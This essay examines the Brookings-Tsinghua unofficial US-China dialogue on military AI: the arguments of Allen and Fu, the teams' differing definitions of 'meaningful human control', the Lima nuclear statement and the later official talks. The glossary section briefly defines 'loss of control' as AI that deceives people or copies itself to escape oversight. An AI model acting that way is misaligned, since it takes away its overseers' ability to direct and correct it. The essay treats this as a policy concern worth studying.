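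The essays also don't discuss advanced AI escaping human control. They are about weapons that fail, spread, or act too fast for people to follow. By February 2026 the subject had become central to the dialogue, and CISS (2026) reported a round in Munich that dealt largely with "loss of control". Fu had apparently thought about it much earlier. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she recalled telling Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, in 2019 that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

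### Is it easier to agree before the weapons exist?

Allen argued for acting quickly mainly because armed forces will not want to give up a system once they have paid for it and built their plans around it. He cited cybersecurity as a warning, since countries started debating rules there in earnest only after they had built a worldwide network and begun to exploit its weaknesses. Most AI-enabled weapons systems were still immature in 2020, so he saw a chance to do better.

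In 2026 the US military ran much of its targeting in Iran through Maven, so a rule against such software would now require it to give up far more than in 2020. This supports that part of the argument, but it doesn't show that the two governments could have agreed on a rule in 2020, when they had no sustained official talks on military AI.

The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker, because lateness was only one of the problems there, and starting earlier would not have made the rules easier to verify. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity expert on the dialogue's team, said at the Brookings webinar that countries had spent a long time on norms for responsible behavior in cyberspace, but that without the right technology it was hard to verify whether anyone kept them. Governments ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules.

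Military AI has the same problem. An inspector can count missiles, but two identical drones may run different software, and only one version may wait for a person's approval. The owner can also switch versions after the inspector leaves. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of CISS named verification and the lack of trust as obstacles to talks on AI and nuclear weapons.

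Nuclear history is also evidence against Allen's rule. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, Fu recounted how the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build their arsenals and only later, after long negotiations, established arms control and ways to verify it. They limited weapons they already had in large numbers. Countries may find it easier to negotiate over weapons they can count and whose dangers they understand than over weapons still being designed.

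Allen's argument works best for rules that a country has its own reasons to follow. Careful testing, for example, makes a military's weapons less likely to hit its own troops, whether or not its rival tests too. Lu made a similar point when he said that safety offers easier common ground, since nobody wants AI to get out of control. Early talks can do a lot for rules like these. But if countries promise not to use a weapon that would win battles, each has to worry that the other will cheat, so they would also need a way to check that both are complying.

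### Restraint and faster adoption

Allen's call for restraint is hard to reconcile with his earlier advice. In 2017 he urged NATO to invest in military AI, and in 2018 he and Husain wrote that the benefits of a faster OODA loop were too great to ignore. In *Noema* he warned that the more deeply armed forces embed AI before countries agree on norms, the less willing they will be to give anything up. If he is right, faster adoption leaves negotiators less time.

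The best defense of Allen is that in August 2020 he had distinguished AI for analysis and planning from weapons that select and kill targets on their own. On that view, a military could quickly adopt AI for logistics and intelligence while holding back on those weapons.

This works for logistics but less well for intelligence, because software that finds targets faster also puts pressure on people to approve strikes faster. Somebody might also argue that the United States needed to build the weapons first to have something to trade away. The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to that view, but Allen could not easily have made that argument in an essay about acting before the weapons were in service.

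Allen also described speed differently to different audiences. In *Noema* he treated it as a shared danger, and in his Pentagon talk a year later he treated it as an advantage. He probably believed it was both. But he never specified which systems the United States should delay while it negotiated, or for how long, so his advice to adopt AI faster was much easier to act on than his advice to hold back.

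### Fu's position in 2025 and 2026

Fu has kept arguing for cooperation, though with less optimism and more blame for Washington. At an event during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she said that work on AI safety should "transcend geopolitical interference" (Fu, 2025, *As long as U.S. and China can cooperate and work together*). She accused the United States of poisoning the atmosphere by trying to block China's technological progress. Zhao's report in the *South China Morning Post*, *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, described her view of the prospects as bleak.

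In Paris, Fu also defended Chinese companies' preference for open-source AI, which outsiders can download and inspect, saying it helps people find security flaws sooner. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher on the same panel, objected that bad actors could misuse it. Fu acknowledged that there were risks. But in 2020 she had warned that AI spreads easily and might end up with hackers, which open release makes more likely.

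That autumn, in her essay on major-power responsibility, Fu cited the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue as proof that the two countries' scholars could still work together. She wrote that its aims included building the law of war into AI-enabled weapons and barring their use against civilian sites like big dams and nuclear power stations. Allen reported nothing this definite about off-limits targets in 2020. Fu also complained that the US government had shown little willingness to work with China on AI governance.

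Her account leaves out American complaints about China. At the Brookings webinar that January, Schneider had said that the United States had already published policies on the military use of AI and was still waiting for similar public statements from China. Fu pointed to a 2021 Chinese position paper on regulating military AI, but other countries can learn little from a call for international rules about how China's own forces will use the technology.

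At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, as the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted. Three months later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI.

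## What has come of the dialogue since Allen left Brookings?

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue continued without Allen. The two teams held their sixth round two months before he resigned and their fourteenth in February 2026. Since he left, they have published glossaries of AI terms. They also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi said the same in Lima months later, but it is unclear whether they took the idea from the dialogue.

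### New leaders and new subjects

Allen was still the American chair at the sixth round, held online on April 7, 2022. He told the teams he hoped their work would be useful to decision-makers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022). Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings, was already the American project lead. Colin Kahl gave a speech at the eighth round, held in Milan in September 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Kahl had recently stepped down as undersecretary of defense for policy. In January 2025 he said he had headed the American delegation for the past couple of years.

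CISS's accounts of later rounds do not mention Allen taking part, and neither institution seems to have explained the handover. Kahl was still attending in November 2025. David Edelman, who directs an MIT project on technology and national security, spoke for the American team at a UN conference in Geneva in mid-2026, alongside Xiao Qian of CISS.

Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the two countries were at their worst. This slightly overstates the pace, because the teams held only three rounds in 2022 and 2023 combined. Allen's departure and the state of relations could each explain the slower pace. The teams then held three rounds in 2024, which brought the total to 11 by January 2025. Two more followed in 2025, in Munich and Dubai, and another in Munich in 2026. In June 2026 Xiao and colleagues still gave the total as 14.

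The subjects changed too. The sixth round was mostly about how to define lethal autonomous weapons, what rules should cover their use, and how to test AI systems before deployment. In Milan the teams also discussed large language models, and an executive from the AI company Anthropic moderated a session. By the Dubai round they were working on how to rank AI risks by severity and running exercises on armed groups and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

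The teams disagreed about how far AI would advance. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Hass said his Chinese colleagues seemed more skeptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds human thinking in general. Lu Chuanying doubted that current methods would lead to it. Jacquelyn Schneider replied that what matters for war is when leaders believe AGI has arrived, because they will then trust it with strategic decisions. A government could therefore give too much control to a system well short of AGI.

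That gap may be narrowing. Xiao (2026) noted in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, the Chinese translation of an article for *Foreign Policy*, that the heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to talk publicly about AGI. She thought the two countries were starting to agree at least on the importance of AI safety.

### Two glossaries instead of one

The teams found early that they lacked shared definitions, so neither could be sure what the other meant. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology work in 2023, said at the webinar that everybody agreed on managing risks but kept running into the question of which risks. Xiao said the teams were encouraged that the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council had published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

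CISS reported that the teams set up a terminology working group at their seventh round and that it first met online on August 10, 2023. The Chinese experts proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with 25 in common. At the time, the teams intended to publish a single joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). By April 2024, Hass and Kahl were describing a more modest plan on the Brookings website, in which the teams would compare definitions their governments' agencies had already published, without trying to agree on shared ones.

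On August 30, 2024, each team published its own glossary. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) had reported "joint interpretation" of 25 terms, but the teams' published definitions differ. The phrase probably meant that both teams had explained the same 25 terms to each other.

"Meaningful human control" is a good example of the differences. The American entry, in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has three parts:

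- Operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons".
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that their action is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have trained on it, well enough to control it effectively.

The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), requires the weapon's actions to be "confirmed by humans at critical mission points", such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes. Those actions must not rely only on the judgment of sensors or of the weapon itself.

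Suppose an operator sends a drone to patrol a stretch of coast for six hours and destroy any air-defense radar it finds. The operator has trained on the drone, knows the area, and has good reason to think nothing civilian there gives off similar signals. This could satisfy the American definition, because the operator made an informed decision before launch. The Chinese definition would require a person to confirm each radar before the drone attacked it.

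The Chinese definition is stricter, but it commits China to very little. CISS notes that the phrase "is not an official military term". Its glossary also repeats a 2022 Chinese government paper on which autonomous weapons are "unacceptable". The paper describes these as weapons that are lethal, act without any human intervention during the mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways people cannot predict. If a weapon must have all five features, adding a recall button to the patrol drone would keep it from being "unacceptable".

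The American definition isn't official either. It comes from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, while Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". So both teams were defining a phrase that neither military had adopted. The exercise was still useful because it gives diplomats who hear both sides endorse "meaningful human control" a reason to ask about the patrol drone.

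In February 2025 the two teams each defined nine more terms, all related to AI risk, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list now includes "loss of control", which covers AI that people can no longer direct or oversee, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.

### Did the dialogue lead to the Lima statement?

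On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that a Chinese government summary made the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement together.

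The dialogue's participants had already agreed on almost the same principle. Seven months earlier, Hass and Kahl wrote that both teams believed humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments could have known this, since the think tanks invited official observers and sent them reports. At the January 2025 webinar, Kahl said the teams were "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not say the dialogue had led them to do so.

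Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further at the same event and said that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is unlikely, because the teams agreed on the nuclear principle before they published any glossary, and neither of the glossaries published that August had an entry on nuclear decisions.

The United States did not need persuading, because the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when it came out. The American promise is also broader than the Lima statement. If a president ordered a counterattack because an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles, the order would meet the Lima statement's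 requirement that a human make the decision. The 2022 policy would also require a human in the steps that produced the warning.

China's reasons for agreeing still need explaining. At Sullivan's briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had recently refused to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out using AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan replied that he could not speak for Beijing. He said only that the two sides had reached the agreement since Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023.

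The refusal in Seoul counts against a strong role for the dialogue. If the reporter had the order of events right, Beijing turned down a similar commitment after its own experts had accepted the principle. China may have objected to something else in the Seoul text or preferred to make the concession directly to the United States. Either way, the experts' agreement was not enough. Officials from the two countries were also in contact that year, and there were other unofficial contacts, including a separate Track II meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand (DefenseScoop, 2024).

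Evidence of a causal link would have to come mainly from the Chinese side. A Chinese official could say that the teams' reports changed the government's position, or an early draft of the Lima sentence might closely follow one of those reports. It would also help to know who proposed the sentence. If American officials took it from their own nuclear policy, the dialogue may still have shown them that Chinese experts could accept it. That seems the most likely contribution, and a useful one, but nobody has published evidence for it.

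The presidents' statement has since influenced the dialogue in turn. In Dubai, a year after Lima, the teams used it as the starting point for a discussion of AI and nuclear weapons.

### The official talks

At Woodside, Biden and Xi had also agreed to start official talks on AI, which the two governments held in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, wrote that the talks emphasized the safety of advanced systems. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reported that the talks produced no decisions or joint statement, though both governments said they were satisfied.

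Hass was blunter in the 2026 Brookings podcast and called the meeting "shambolic". He said the diplomats had not prepared for it, so each side arrived with its own idea of the agenda and what the talks would achieve.

This reflects badly on the unofficial dialogue too, because preparing for official talks is one of the main things Track II is supposed to do. After more than four years of meetings, the two teams still had different hopes for those talks. In April 2024 Hass and Kahl wanted the governments to discuss military AI, while Xiao and Zhu thought it was probably too sensitive for the agenda. The teams foresaw the problem but had no power to set the agenda.

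The governments held no more formal AI talks for over two years. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new official dialogue. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed it on May 19, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had asked for such a dialogue. The newsletter aisafetychina noted that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had also called for reviving the official talks at Davos that January.

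After a second summit, in September, the United States announced the dialogue and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. If an American drone fired on a Chinese ship because of a software fault, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing chose a response.

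Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

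Bessent's version would cover far more than the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But the Lima wording is in an official readout that later officials can cite. The word "involved" is also as vague as the "appropriate" oversight in Allen's 2020 essay. China's phrase doesn't settle how much control people must have, because in the CISS glossary even a highly autonomous weapon can "always remain under human control" as long as people can intervene at any time.

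### Does Track II work?

Edelman argued for Track II mostly on practical grounds. He said officials do not have time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, so they depend on outsiders to develop ideas that they can then adopt or disown. Hass, who like Edelman has worked in government, acknowledged hearing plenty of skepticism about such talks there. Xiao argued that experts should do the research before their governments are ready to talk. The teams held five rounds during the gap in official AI talks between 2024 and 2026, which supports Xiao's argument.

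Some people outside the dialogue also see value in such talks. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) called meetings of this kind a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote in China-US Focus that the US and Chinese governments wanted such different things on AI that unofficial talks would do more for security than official ones.

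One limit of Weitz's argument is that experts may find it easier to agree because they don't have to give anything up. They can endorse a rule on autonomous weapons, but only a government can change what its navy buys. Edelman claimed only that Track II should bring better ideas, not that it has more access than official talks.

Political tensions also affect the dialogue, though it is meant to survive them. Xiao said it became harder to hold whenever new sanctions came out. She thought the teams had achieved their original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, but admitted tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and "to some degree limited". Fu had urged both teams in 2022 to explore confidence-building measures, but Xiao said falling trust and competition over technology had made it less certain that the two countries could establish any.

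A more basic objection is that the dialogue may not reach the right people. Three weeks before John Allen resigned, Gregory C. Allen (2022) argued in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that China's military did not want to talk. The dialogue only partly solves this problem. Its Chinese team has included retired senior colonels and two scholars from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the military. They can explain how Chinese officers think and perhaps carry ideas back, but they do not command any forces.

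More access would also carry a risk. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, warned in *Topics for track IIs* that these talks could reveal AI capabilities that governments want to keep secret. The people who know most about how a military uses AI could reveal the most, so both governments have a reason to keep them out of the talks.
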